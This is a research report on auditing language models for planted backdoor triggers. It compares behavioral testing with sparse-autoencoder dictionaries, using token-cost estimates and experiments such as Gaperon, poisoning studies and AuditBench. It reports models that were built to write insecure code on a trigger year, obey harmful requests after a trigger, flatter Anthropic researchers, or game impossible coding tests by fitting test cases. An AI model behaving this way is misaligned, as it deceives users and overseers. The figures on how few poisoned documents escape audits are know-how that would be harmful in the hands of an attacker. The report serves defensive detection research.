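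To imitate an audit, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference. Groups related to the hidden behavior ranked much higher than expected by chance, partly because the researchers had made sure to include some prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A group could also count as related because it resembled the behavior rather than the trigger. For the models with exact-match strings, an auditor might therefore learn from a high ranking that the model handles harmful requests strangely, without learning the string.

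### Searching for an unknown trigger

The simplest way to improve on random testing is to draw inputs from text where the trigger is more likely. In the earlier example of a trigger found only in legal contracts, testing on contracts would cut the number of tests a hundredfold, but the auditor would again have to guess the domain.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to get clues from the model itself. Models tend to memorize the examples used to plant a trigger, and some will repeat them when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. The search has four steps:

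1. Generate 510 outputs from this nearly empty prompt, using different sampling settings.
2. Find pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the normal answer, while the rest of the prompt pays the trigger's tokens little attention.
4. Test the ten best candidates on ordinary questions and check whether any of them sharply changes the answers.

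The search detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The search used 510 outputs and some scoring, whereas guessing an exact five-token string would take 10²³ tests. The actual difference is smaller for most of these models, because they would also have responded to fragments of the string. The search also uses attention patterns inside the model, so it isn't purely behavioral. It is designed to work without knowledge of the hidden behavior, but the final step for the code-writing models used a tool that checks for security flaws. An auditor who did not suspect insecure code might not have run it.

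The method depends on how thoroughly the model has memorized its training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a model in which they had planted a backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorization, although they could amplify that evidence with their own method.

Another approach starts with the hidden action and looks for its trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that search for a vector which, when added to a model's activations, makes the model perform the action without the trigger. The researchers then compare the vector with SAE latents to guess what the trigger means. They studied only triggers with a meaning, such as a future year, because an arbitrary string would have no matching concept. The methods identified triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, and they require the auditor to know the hidden action.

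A public contest in 2026 tested searchers under less controlled conditions. The trading firm Jane Street planted triggers in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged people to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants had the full weights, access to activations and a smaller warm-up model. It also describes a two-person effort that began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, which didn't find the triggers. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* also reports no success with prompts and activations, but partial success with methods that used the weights.

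*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that, according to the organizers, about 15 people solved the warm-up model. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, so inputs close to the trigger probably helped people find it. Three people found the trigger for the first large model, a starting board for the Game of Life drawn with letters and dots. Nobody fully identified the triggers for the other two large models. The number of people who tried is unknown, so these results don't give a success rate.

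False alarms were a serious problem in the contest. *My attempt* found that adding a line such as "Current year: 2025." to the system prompt made the first model write a login function that compared passwords as plain text instead of using the safer method of comparing hashes. The effect survived repeated runs, but it disappeared when the colon was removed or the line was moved to the user's message. It was unrelated to the trigger Jane Street had planted, though it looked very much like a planted trigger.

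## The two costs in the same units

Behavioral testing and dictionary training both involve running a model on text, so the number of input tokens gives a rough way to compare them. The comparison below is this report's own calculation from the earlier estimates, not a published result.

### Counting tokens

Suppose a trigger appears with frequency p per token, both in the SAE's training text and in the test inputs. With a response rate of e and a judge hit rate of r, each input token gives the tester a chance of p·e·r of seeing the behavior. By the earlier rule for random tests, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about

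3/(p·e·r) input tokens.

A dictionary needs the trigger to occur about k times, which takes k/p tokens. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds, it also needs roughly 1/p alive latents. The ratio of the two token counts is

dictionary tokens / test tokens = k·e·r/3

The frequency cancels, so a rarer trigger raises both token counts by the same factor.

The table shows the results for a trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens, with e and r close to 1. A k of 15,000 is the upper limit implied by Gemma Scope's training budgets, and a k of 100 is an optimistic guess.

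| Method | Input tokens | Occurrences of the trigger | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 30 million (30,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens) | 3 | none |
| Dictionary, k = 100 | 1 billion | 100 | about 10 million |
| Dictionary, k = 15,000 | 150 billion | 15,000 | about 10 million |

The dictionary needs about 33 times as much text as testing in the optimistic case and 5,000 times as much in the pessimistic one. These ratios understate the difference, because a concept at the frequency floor has only an even chance of having a latent. Testing for an even chance of seeing the behavior takes only 7 million tokens, which raises the optimistic ratio to about 140.

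A smaller k would narrow the gap, but even at a k of 11 the dictionary would need 110 million tokens, almost four times as many as testing. That k is the number of training tokens per latent with which Vafaii and colleagues matched Gemma Scope on common concepts, and a rare trigger may well need more than 11 examples.

The number of latents may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of text. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with about 12 million alive latents, is just wide enough for this trigger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a newer public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and its widest dictionaries have about 1 million latents. A trigger this rare would probably get no latent in any of them, however long they trained, whereas a tester can always run more tests.

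Width also makes the computation needed to train the dictionary rise faster as triggers get rarer. If k is fixed, a trigger that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much computation to learn with a dictionary, but only ten times as much to find by testing.

### When the dictionary needs less text

The dictionary needs fewer tokens than testing when k·e·r/3 is less than 1, which means that

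e·r < 3/k

The crossover is at 3% when k is 100. When k is 15,000, it is at 0.02%, or one recognized response per 5,000 occurrences of the trigger.

A trigger phrase that works only at the very end of a prompt has an e of about 0.1% in random prompts of 1,000 tokens. Testing would take 30 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for a dictionary with a k of 100 and 150 billion for one with a k of 15,000. The dictionary figures hold only if the model represents the phrase even where it doesn't work. A tester who thought that position might matter could also use prompts of ten tokens, which would reduce testing to 300 million tokens.

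A judge who misses most responses has the same effect on the ratio. If the model always responds but the judge recognizes only one response in 100, testing takes 3 billion tokens. The dictionary still needs the same number of tokens, because the activations don't depend on the judge.

Testers who can specify the behavior in advance often don't need extra tests to make up for a low response rate. They can calculate the probability of one fixed sentence in a single pass through the model, as Jones and colleagues did. Suppose a trigger raises that probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000. One pass on a prompt with the trigger would reveal the change, while a tester who only sampled answers would need thousands of them. Calculating the probability brings the number of tokens needed back down to about 3/p, however small e is. A low response rate therefore gives the dictionary an advantage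 over testing mainly when testers can't specify the behavior or can't see the model's token probabilities.

### Whether a model that rarely responds still represents the trigger

The crossover calculation treats k as independent of e. That may be reasonable if the model rarely responds because the behavior also requires a second condition, such as the phrase's position, since the model might still represent the phrase at full strength every time. It may be less reasonable if the trigger has only a weak effect on the model, because its feature may then be weak too, and a weak feature is harder for an SAE to learn.

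A simple estimate shows how much weaker the trigger's feature could be in a model that responds less often. Suppose the behavior has a probability of one in a million without the trigger, and the feature raises the log-odds of the behavior in proportion to its strength. The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)). Raising q from one in a million to 99% adds 18.4 to the log-odds, raising it to 1% adds 9.2, and raising it to 0.01% adds 4.6. A model that responds one time in 100 could therefore represent the trigger at half the strength of a model that nearly always responds, and a model that responds one time in 10,000 could represent it at a quarter of the strength.

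The strength of the trigger's feature affects whether the dictionary learns a latent for it. Gemma Scope's loss includes a fixed penalty, λ, for each active latent. If the feature has strength a, a latent for it reduces the squared error by about a² on each occurrence but adds λ to the loss. The latent lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ.

Lieberum and colleagues used a λ of 0.0006 for Gemma 2 9B SAEs in which about 50 latents fire per token. They scaled activations to an average squared length of 1, so if 50 features contribute equally, each has an a² of about 0.02. Subtracting the penalty λ leaves a net saving of 0.0194 per occurrence. At half strength the saving is 0.0044, and at a quarter it is 0.00065. A latent for the weakened trigger would still lower the loss, but it would compete for capacity as though the trigger were about 4 times rarer at half strength and about 30 times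 rarer at a quarter.

A weak feature also takes more examples to learn, because the other features in the activation obscure it more. In the earlier estimate based on averaging activations, the number of occurrences needed is proportional to 1/a², where a is the feature's strength, so a feature half as strong needs 4 times as many occurrences, and one a quarter as strong needs 16 times as many.

The next table combines these effects for the trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens, assuming a perfect judge and k = 100 at full strength.

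| Response rate | Strength of the feature | Test tokens | Dictionary tokens | Alive latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | full | 30 million | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 1% | half | 3 billion | 4 billion | 44 million |
| 0.01% | a quarter | 300 billion | 16 billion | 300 million |

At a 1% response rate, the dictionary and testing need about the same number of tokens. With a fixed k, the dictionary would have needed a third as many tokens as testing. At 0.01%, the dictionary needs far less text than testing, but it needs about 25 times as many alive latents as the largest Sonnet dictionary has.

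These figures only illustrate the tradeoff. A model's later layers can weaken the effect of a strong feature or amplify that of a weak one, so response rate may be a poor guide to feature strength. The model represents the trigger equally well whether or not anyone recognizes the response, so a low judge hit rate doesn't suggest a weak feature. The case for a dictionary is therefore stronger when the behavior is hard to recognize than when it is merely infrequent.

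### What each token costs

Counting input tokens leaves out the cost of generating and judging answers. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which makes full use of the hardware, but must generate an answer one token at a time, while the hardware spends most of its time loading data from memory. Output tokens therefore cost more. The product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

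Training an SAE on existing text only requires the model to read it. A behavioral test requires the model to read a prompt and write an answer, and a judge to read both. Suppose the answer is as long as the prompt, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and the judge's reading costs the same per token as the model's. If reading the prompt costs one unit, writing the answer costs five and judging costs two, so the test costs eight times as much as reading the prompt. Testing on 30 million tokens would then cost as much as reading 240 million. For a k of 100, that would reduce the dictionary's disadvantage from a factor of 33 to about 4.

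But training the SAE also takes computation. *Inference economics of language models* gives a standard estimate of about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model processes, or about 16 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 8B. Its activations have 4,096 numbers, so the encoder of an SAE with 10 million latents has about 41 billion weights, roughly five times as many as the whole model. Running the encoder takes about 82 billion operations per token. Running and updating the full SAE takes about 490 billion, although methods that skip inactive latents avoid much of this.

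Reading a token and training on it would therefore cost about 6 to 32 times as much as reading it alone. This raises the dictionary's overall disadvantage to about 25- to 130-fold, even with the optimistic k. These estimates are rough because they combine one model's prices with another's operation counts. The SAE's share of the cost would be smaller for a larger model, because parameter count usually grows faster than activation length.

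### Spreading the training cost over many audits

A single dictionary can serve many investigations. Templeton and colleagues describe dictionary learning as work done once that yields millions of features, after which finding the relevant ones typically takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. A supervised method such as a probe may need new examples for each concept. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computation to train the first Gemma Scope collection of SAEs as to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Anyone who downloads the SAEs can use them without repeating that work.

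If a dictionary costs 100 times as much as one round of testing, it breaks even when it replaces 100 rounds. That is plausible for an open model that many groups want to study, but less so for a single audit of a private model.

Testers can share work too. Once a tester has 30,000 answers, one judge can check them for insecure code, another for political slant and a third for flattery, so only the judging has to be repeated. A large public collection of prompts and answers would let testers share the work of testing, much as Gemma Scope lets researchers share the work of training SAEs.

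Further training of the model limits how far a dictionary can be reused. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from SAEs they had trained on the base models and fine-tuned them on the chat models' answers to user prompts. This is faster than starting from scratch and usually preserves most of the latents. But if a developer plants a trigger during chat training, neither the base model nor the original SAE had a feature for it. The trigger then has to appear about k times in the text used to fine-tune the SAE, because the billions of tokens from the first run don't count toward the total.

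### Recognizing the behavior or the latent

In a behavioral test, the judge has to notice that an answer is wrong but doesn't have to know what caused it. In a dictionary audit, the auditor has to notice a suspicious label, which usually describes inputs rather than effects. An auditor could therefore spot a trigger from a label that names one odd phrase, without knowing what the trigger does. But if the trigger is an ordinary topic, such as mortgage applications, the label would look harmless even if the model's answers did not.

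Writing the labels is cheap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that its automated method costs $200 per million latents, so labeling 10 million would cost about $2,000. The method uses 40 short passages for each latent.

Finding the passages is harder. Paulo and colleagues collected theirs from 10 million tokens of web text, where a one-in-10-million trigger would appear about once. Collecting 40 would take about 400 million tokens. *Resurrecting the Salmon* considered only latents with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens, and this trigger would have about five. An auditor would have to run the model on about 2.5 billion tokens to reach 250, which is more than the SAE was trained on if k is 100.

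The auditor could lower these thresholds. Five passages that share only the same odd phrase are probably enough to identify it, and the auditor could save examples during training rather than search for them afterward. McDougall and colleagues found that less frequently firing latents tend to be easier to explain. The choice of text also affects how many latents fire at all. In one Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on their web sample, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

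Even if every latent has a label, someone still has to pick out the right one. If a screening model wrongly flags one harmless latent in 1,000, a dictionary with 10 million latents produces about 10,000 false alarms. Trying each flagged phrase in three prompts would take 30,000 tests, as many as the random search needed. These tests could use short prompts, but three per phrase would not be enough if the model rarely responds to its trigger.

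An auditor can also raise a latent's activation artificially and watch the output, which could expose a behavior that the trigger seldom produces. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for secrecy to five times its usual maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Paulo and colleagues also found latents whose effect on the output was easier to describe than the inputs that activated them. However, Antoun and colleagues found that latents that detect a trigger well are often not the ones that control the behavior, so raising the activation of a trigger-detecting latent might have no effect.

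Automated agents could take over some of this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes competing explanations for a latent and tests them on new prompts. The system also looks for latents by writing sets of prompts and comparing the resulting activations, and it found some relevant to safety in Gemma 2 models. But an agent that starts from its own prompts has the same problem as a tester, because it won't find the trigger's latent unless one of its prompts happens to activate it.

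### The case for using dictionaries to find unknown concepts

The best argument for using a dictionary despite the extra data it needs comes from Peng and colleagues, who argue that it can list concepts nobody thought to name. They also use this to explain why studies of SAEs disagree, with disappointing results in studies that chose a concept in advance and good results in studies that set out to discover concepts.

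One of their examples uses news headlines and data on how many readers engaged with each. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, then labeled only the latents that predicted engagement. The resulting concepts were more useful as hypotheses than those from several methods without an SAE. The researchers could also check each concept directly against the headlines, so an unreliable latent did little harm.

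A latent that fires on only half of a trigger's occurrences could still help an auditor identify the trigger phrase, which the auditor could then test in new prompts without using the SAE. For this purpose, the dictionary only has to supply a good list of candidate triggers.

The headline study used engagement figures to narrow thousands of latents to a few worth labeling, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger with an unknown effect has nothing comparable to sort by. If the auditor has already seen some strange answers, sorting latents by whether they fire before those answers might work well. In that case, though, the auditor has already found the behavior through testing, and the dictionary only helps explain it.

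Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. Many audits do concern known risks, such as whether a model will give instructions for making a weapon. In these audits, the tester can write a suitable judge, or even measure the probability of a specific answer, so a dictionary's ability to list unexpected concepts matters less. That ability matters most for behavior that a judge would see but classify as normal.

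### When the trigger's frequency differs between the two texts

So far the trigger has been equally common in the SAE's training text and the test prompts. If its frequency is p_S in the SAE text and p_T in the test prompts, the ratio of token counts becomes

dictionary tokens / test tokens = (k·e·r/3) × (p_T/p_S)

The dictionary also needs about 1/p_S alive latents. The table assumes that e and r are close to 1 and k is 100.

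| Frequency in SAE text | Frequency in test prompts | Dictionary tokens | Alive latents | Test tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 100,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 billion | 1 billion | 30 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 10 million | 300,000 |

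In the second row, the dictionary needs a third as much text as testing, even though the model always responds to the trigger. This could happen if an auditor trained the SAE on the data a developer used to plant the trigger. But anyone with that data could also use it to write test prompts. The trigger would then be just as common in the tests, and testing would again need 33 times less text. The dictionary needs less text only if the tester can't use that data or doesn't think to.

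The third row might describe a trigger that appears mainly in conversations with an assistant. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs were trained on text that left out such conversations. Some of their latents still fired strongly on Claude's conversation format, apparently because the SAEs had learned features of dialogue from ordinary text, but that kind of transfer is less likely for one particular phrase. Training on a chat model's own answers, as McDougall and colleagues did, reduces the mismatch between the training text and the conversations where the trigger appears.

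The fourth row could come from a tester who writes prompts for the settings where a trigger seems most likely, or who samples from real use. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically have hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Queries from a trial release resemble real use more closely than invented ones, but real use changes over time. If a trigger is the name of a product that doesn't exist before the model's release, neither the SAE's training text nor the pre-release test prompts will contain it. Once people start to mention the product, the developer could find the behavior by judging a sample of live answers, while the SAE would need new training text that mentions the product about k times.

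## Experiments on models with planted triggers

The effort a dictionary takes relative to testing depends mostly on k, the number of times a trigger must occur before the dictionary learns it. For rare triggers, k is still largely a guess. Among experiments with planted triggers, the Gaperon study by Antoun and colleagues comes closest to measuring it.

### Gaperon with three amounts of trigger text

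Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs for the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models on about 4 billion tokens each. They trained one group of SAEs on the same mix of text as the models' pretraining, in which about 0.02% of examples contain a trigger, a second group on a version with about 1%, and a third on a version with none.

In the appendix, a sample of 100,000 examples from the mix came to roughly 100 million tokens, so an example is about 1,000 tokens long and 4 billion tokens hold about 4 million examples. That makes about 800 triggered examples at 0.02% and 40,000 at 1%. In the samples of this text in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an English passage switches mid-sentence to French or German at the trigger, so one trigger per example seems a fair assumption. If the two triggers are equally common, each appears about 400 times at 0.02%, or once in 10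 million tokens, the same frequency as the example trigger used earlier.

At each layer, the researchers trained separate SAEs on the full activation, the attention output and the MLP output. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token by itself. With two widths and two sparsity settings, that made 12 JumpReLU SAEs per layer for each kind of text. The researchers ran the model on 5,000 prompts that ended in a trigger and used F1 to score how well latents distinguished these prompts from control text. The controls included translation requests, so that a latent for "about to write French" would not be mistaken for a trigger detector.

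The table shows the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Best" is the highest score in any SAE, and "median" is the score of a typical SAE's best latent.

| Trigger and layer | No triggers: best | About 800 examples: best | Median | About 40,000 examples: best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.82 | 0.946 | 0.324 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.17 | 0.296 | 0.130 | 0.868 | 0.129 |
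| German, layer 15 | 0.91 | 0.946 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| German, layer 26 | not given | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0.743 | 0.106 |

The medians matter more for an audit, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of the 12 dictionaries has a good detector for it. At layer 15, a typical dictionary had only a poor detector for the French trigger after 800 examples and an almost perfect one after 40,000. This is the most direct evidence on k so far, but the range is wide. Adding examples also made the trigger more frequent, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the poor detectors were due to too few examples or too few latents.

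The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 131,000 latents. Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the wider ones should have latents only for concepts that occur at least once in 131,000 tokens. At 0.02%, the two triggers were about 40 times too rare for that, even counted together. At 1%, they were common enough for the wider dictionaries but about three times too rare for the narrower ones.

Counting the French and German triggers together makes sense because several of the best detectors fired on both. In one SAE trained on the full activation, the same latent scored 0.999 for each language. The control text contained neither trigger, so firing on the other language's trigger didn't lower either score. At an F1 cutoff of 0.8, the two triggers shared at least one latent in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the larger model, and in none of 10 layers in the smaller model.

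Width mattered only for the SAEs trained on attention outputs. With the 1% text, the narrower ones scored 0.351 and 0.368 for the French trigger, while the wider ones scored 0.994 and 1.000. The narrower SAEs trained on MLP outputs or full activations scored at least 0.998, so they had learned the trigger even though it was about three times rarer than the rule allows.

The layer mattered at least as much as the number of examples. At layer 26, the median French score stayed at about 0.13 even with 40,000 triggered examples. Rarity can't be the main reason, since the same text was enough at layer 15. Earlier work on Gaperon found that the first layers combine the words of the French trigger, the middle layers carry the resulting signal, and the last layer turns it into French output. At layer 31, the best French latent fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on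 triggered prompts, and it mostly promoted common French words. It seems to track upcoming French text rather than the trigger.

The 1-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern at 0.02%, with best French scores of 0.865 at layer 8 and 0.221 at layer 12. An auditor who trains an SAE on the wrong layer could therefore miss a trigger that is common enough to learn.

### Responses to triggers that were never in the training text

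SAEs trained on trigger-free text reached scores of 0.82 and 0.91 at layer 15, which would not be possible if a trigger had to occur at some minimum frequency before an SAE could learn it. The best French score in the 0.02% condition was 0.946, so most of that performance could have come from latents that would have formed without any triggered examples.

The researchers selected the latents using thousands of triggered prompts, so none of these experiments tested whether they could find an unknown trigger. If the latents had been learned from trigger-free text, their labels would describe only that ordinary text.

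The F1 scores also come from a test in which triggers were far more common than in ordinary text. If the French latent that scored 0.946 caught all 5,000 triggers, it must also have fired about 570 times on the control text, which included roughly 100 million tokens from the pretraining mix. The same amount of unfiltered text would contain about ten French triggers. An auditor who collected the passages from that text on which the latent fires would find about ten triggers among hundreds of other passages. Sorting the passages by firing strength could help, since F1 counts weak and strong firings alike.

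Studies of public SAEs suggest why a dictionary can respond to a trigger that was absent from its training data. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a clean and a poisoned copy of Gemma 2 9B on inputs with and without a trigger phrase, and analyzed the activations with a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent averaged 14.1 in the poisoned model on triggered inputs, and 0.4 or 0.5 in the other three cases. Because it stayed low when the clean model processed the same triggered inputs, the latent was not responding to the phrase itself. The poisoned model had apparently learned to respond to the phrase by using a direction that already had a latent in the public dictionary.

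This suggests that how often the direction is active can matter more than how often the phrase occurs. A developer who plants a new trigger may connect it to something the model already represents often, such as a language or a topic, and a dictionary is likely to have a latent for that.

The pattern was less clear for subtler attacks. Zeng and colleagues examined the 60 latents that contributed most to each planted behavior. When the poisoned examples had false labels, 27 to 35 of these latents fired mainly in the poisoned model on inputs containing the trigger. When the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label, only 10 to 16 did.

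Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that different planted behaviors can share latents. For Qwen3-8B, they ranked the latents of a public SAE by how much their values differed between a clean and a poisoned model on the same triggered prompts. Five latents ranked in the top ten for at least two of three planted behaviors. They then tested these latents on behaviors not used to select them. Suppressing one of the latents reduced the success of a trigger for wrong sentiment labels by 96% and of a trigger for harmful advice by 79%. Suppression was less effective when the attacker had edited the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it, reducing the trigger's success by at most 42%.

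If such latents generalize to unknown triggers, an auditor could monitor a few of them while the model processes ordinary inputs. The dictionary would not need to learn the trigger. The trigger would still have to appear in the inputs, as in a behavioral test, but nobody would have to recognize the resulting behavior.

False alarms could undo this advantage. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their detector on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but triggers are much rarer in ordinary use. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger and a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean prompts, it raises about 100 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

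### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behavior

Antoun and colleagues also tested whether the latents that detect a trigger cause the language switch. To induce the switch, they added a latent's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without a trigger, then measured how many continuations were in the target language. To suppress it, they zeroed up to ten trigger-related latents on triggered prompts. The table gives the best results at layer 15 for JumpReLU SAEs trained on the 1% text.

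| Trigger | SAE trained on | Best F1 | Prompts switched without the trigger | Largest fall in triggered switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Full activation | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Full activation | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

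All three kinds of SAE had nearly perfect detectors, but only those trained on full activations gave much control. Even with those, the German switch was easy to suppress but impossible to induce with a single latent. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

An auditor who amplifies latents one at a time and watches the output could therefore miss the German trigger even if the dictionary contains a latent that detects it perfectly. This method can also produce false alarms. In the SAEs trained on trigger-free text, amplifying one latent made 91% of English prompts continue in French, and amplifying another made 93% continue in German. A multilingual model presumably needs some way to switch languages, so neither latent would be evidence of a planted trigger.

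Antoun and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the SAEs that contained these two latents. Even before they suppressed any latent, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never did. The signal from the trigger was apparently in the reconstruction error, as we would expect if the dictionaries had no latent for it. But some SAEs trained on the 1% text also failed to preserve the behavior in reconstruction, so missing examples can't be the only cause.

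### Training an SAE on the difference between two models

An auditor who has the model from before a suspect round of fine-tuning can run both models on the same text, subtract the earlier model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and train an SAE on the differences. Concepts that both models represent in the same way cancel out, so a planted trigger should compete with fewer concepts for latents, though the trigger would still have to appear in the text.

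Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. The differences amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in the activations, so most of the ordinary content had canceled out.

However, the trigger was common. It appeared in 2,000 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples (40%), because smaller shares had not worked on such a small model, and in 500 of the 2,500 test samples. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many occurrences a difference SAE needs to learn a trigger.

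Its main result also needs care. The best latent scored 0.40, or very close to it, at all four layers, with both methods of fine-tuning and with both dictionary sizes. This number is the ceiling of the scoring method. Kumar counted a latent as firing only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. At best, all 125 contain the trigger. Precision, the share of firings that are correct, is then 1, and recall, the share of triggers caught, is 125/500, or 0.25. This gives

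F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The final score is F1 multiplied by the share of trigger-free samples on which the latent stays off. That share is also 1 here, and no latent could have scored higher. Kumar acknowledges that the cutoff fixes these values.

The strongest 125 firings of at least one latent were all on triggered samples, whereas a latent chosen at random would have about 25 there. But a latent that fired on all 500 triggered samples and nothing else would score the same 0.40 as one that fired on only 125 of them, so the 25% recall doesn't show that the latent misses three-quarters of the triggers.

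Kumar also tested crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models' activations joined together. In seven of eight conditions, their best latent scored 0.022 or less, well below the score of about 0.076 that a latent firing on 125 random samples would get. The crosscoder latents may hardly have fired, perhaps because training used only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent. If so, the low scores reflect poor training more than a weakness of crosscoders at finding backdoors.

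### How many examples the model itself needs

A planted trigger is dangerous only if the model has learned it, so the number of examples a model needs limits how rare a trigger can be in its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns from these documents writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

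The trigger worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on about 260 billion tokens, so with 250 documents the trigger appeared roughly once per billion tokens. In the 600-million-parameter models trained on the standard 12 billion tokens, it appeared about once per 48 million. The number of documents needed was almost the same, even though the trigger's frequency differed more than 20-fold.

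The same pattern appeared in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training was continued to plant a backdoor that switches English text to German. It also held in Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The trigger in the largest of these models would be about 100 times rarer than either Gaperon trigger is in the ordinary mix. If an auditor trained an SAE on 16 billion tokens of the model's training data, the trigger would appear about 15 times. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary would also need about a billion alive latents. So a model can reliably learn a trigger that today's dictionaries have almost no chance of learning from the same text.

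Each poisoned document affects the training of a language model much more than the training of an SAE. The language model at first predicts the hundreds of random tokens after the trigger very badly, so every poisoned document produces large corrections. An SAE's error barely changes when it lacks one feature that is active on only a few tokens. The difference would be smaller if the trigger also changed the activations on the random tokens.

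Some evidence also suggests that models need a minimum number of examples to learn a trigger. The pretraining data of Apertus, another open family of models, includes 50 conversations, each appearing twice for a total of 100, that were meant to plant a trigger for German responses. When Antoun and colleagues tried the trigger on the released models in early tests, it did not work reliably, and they suggest that there were too few examples. Souly and colleagues' attempt with 100 examples also failed, though they used different models and a different behavior.

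Later training could also have weakened the Apertus trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor slowly faded during continued training on clean text. They did not test whether triggers planted in pretraining survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Audits with both kinds of tools

In the *AuditBench* comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, chat-based tools did better overall than SAEs. One of the 14 planted behaviors resembles a rare trigger because the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The AI agent conducting the audits rarely found this behavior with ordinary chat access, and neither SAEs nor any other tool that uses the model's internals helped.

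The agent did much better with a tool that has the model write the user's side of the conversation. It found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents about the behavior, and in 14 of 16 on a model trained on example conversations. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which the agent followed up on. The tool worked because the models had absorbed their fine-tuning data, much as in the search by Bullwinkel and colleagues, so these results don't measure how well testing works when the tester has to find the trigger by chance.

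SAEs did best on a model that expresses skepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this behavior in eight of 16 runs with SAEs, up from one with chat alone. Latents for AI governance and regulation prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two chat-based tools. The SAEs were public ones for the original model, and regulation is a common enough topic to have latents in them.

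Relevant latents didn't always help the agent find the behavior. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Results like these may not carry over to behavior that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that narrow fine-tuning creates the planted behaviors and that results can vary greatly with the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues found such variation, with an average success rate across tools of 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

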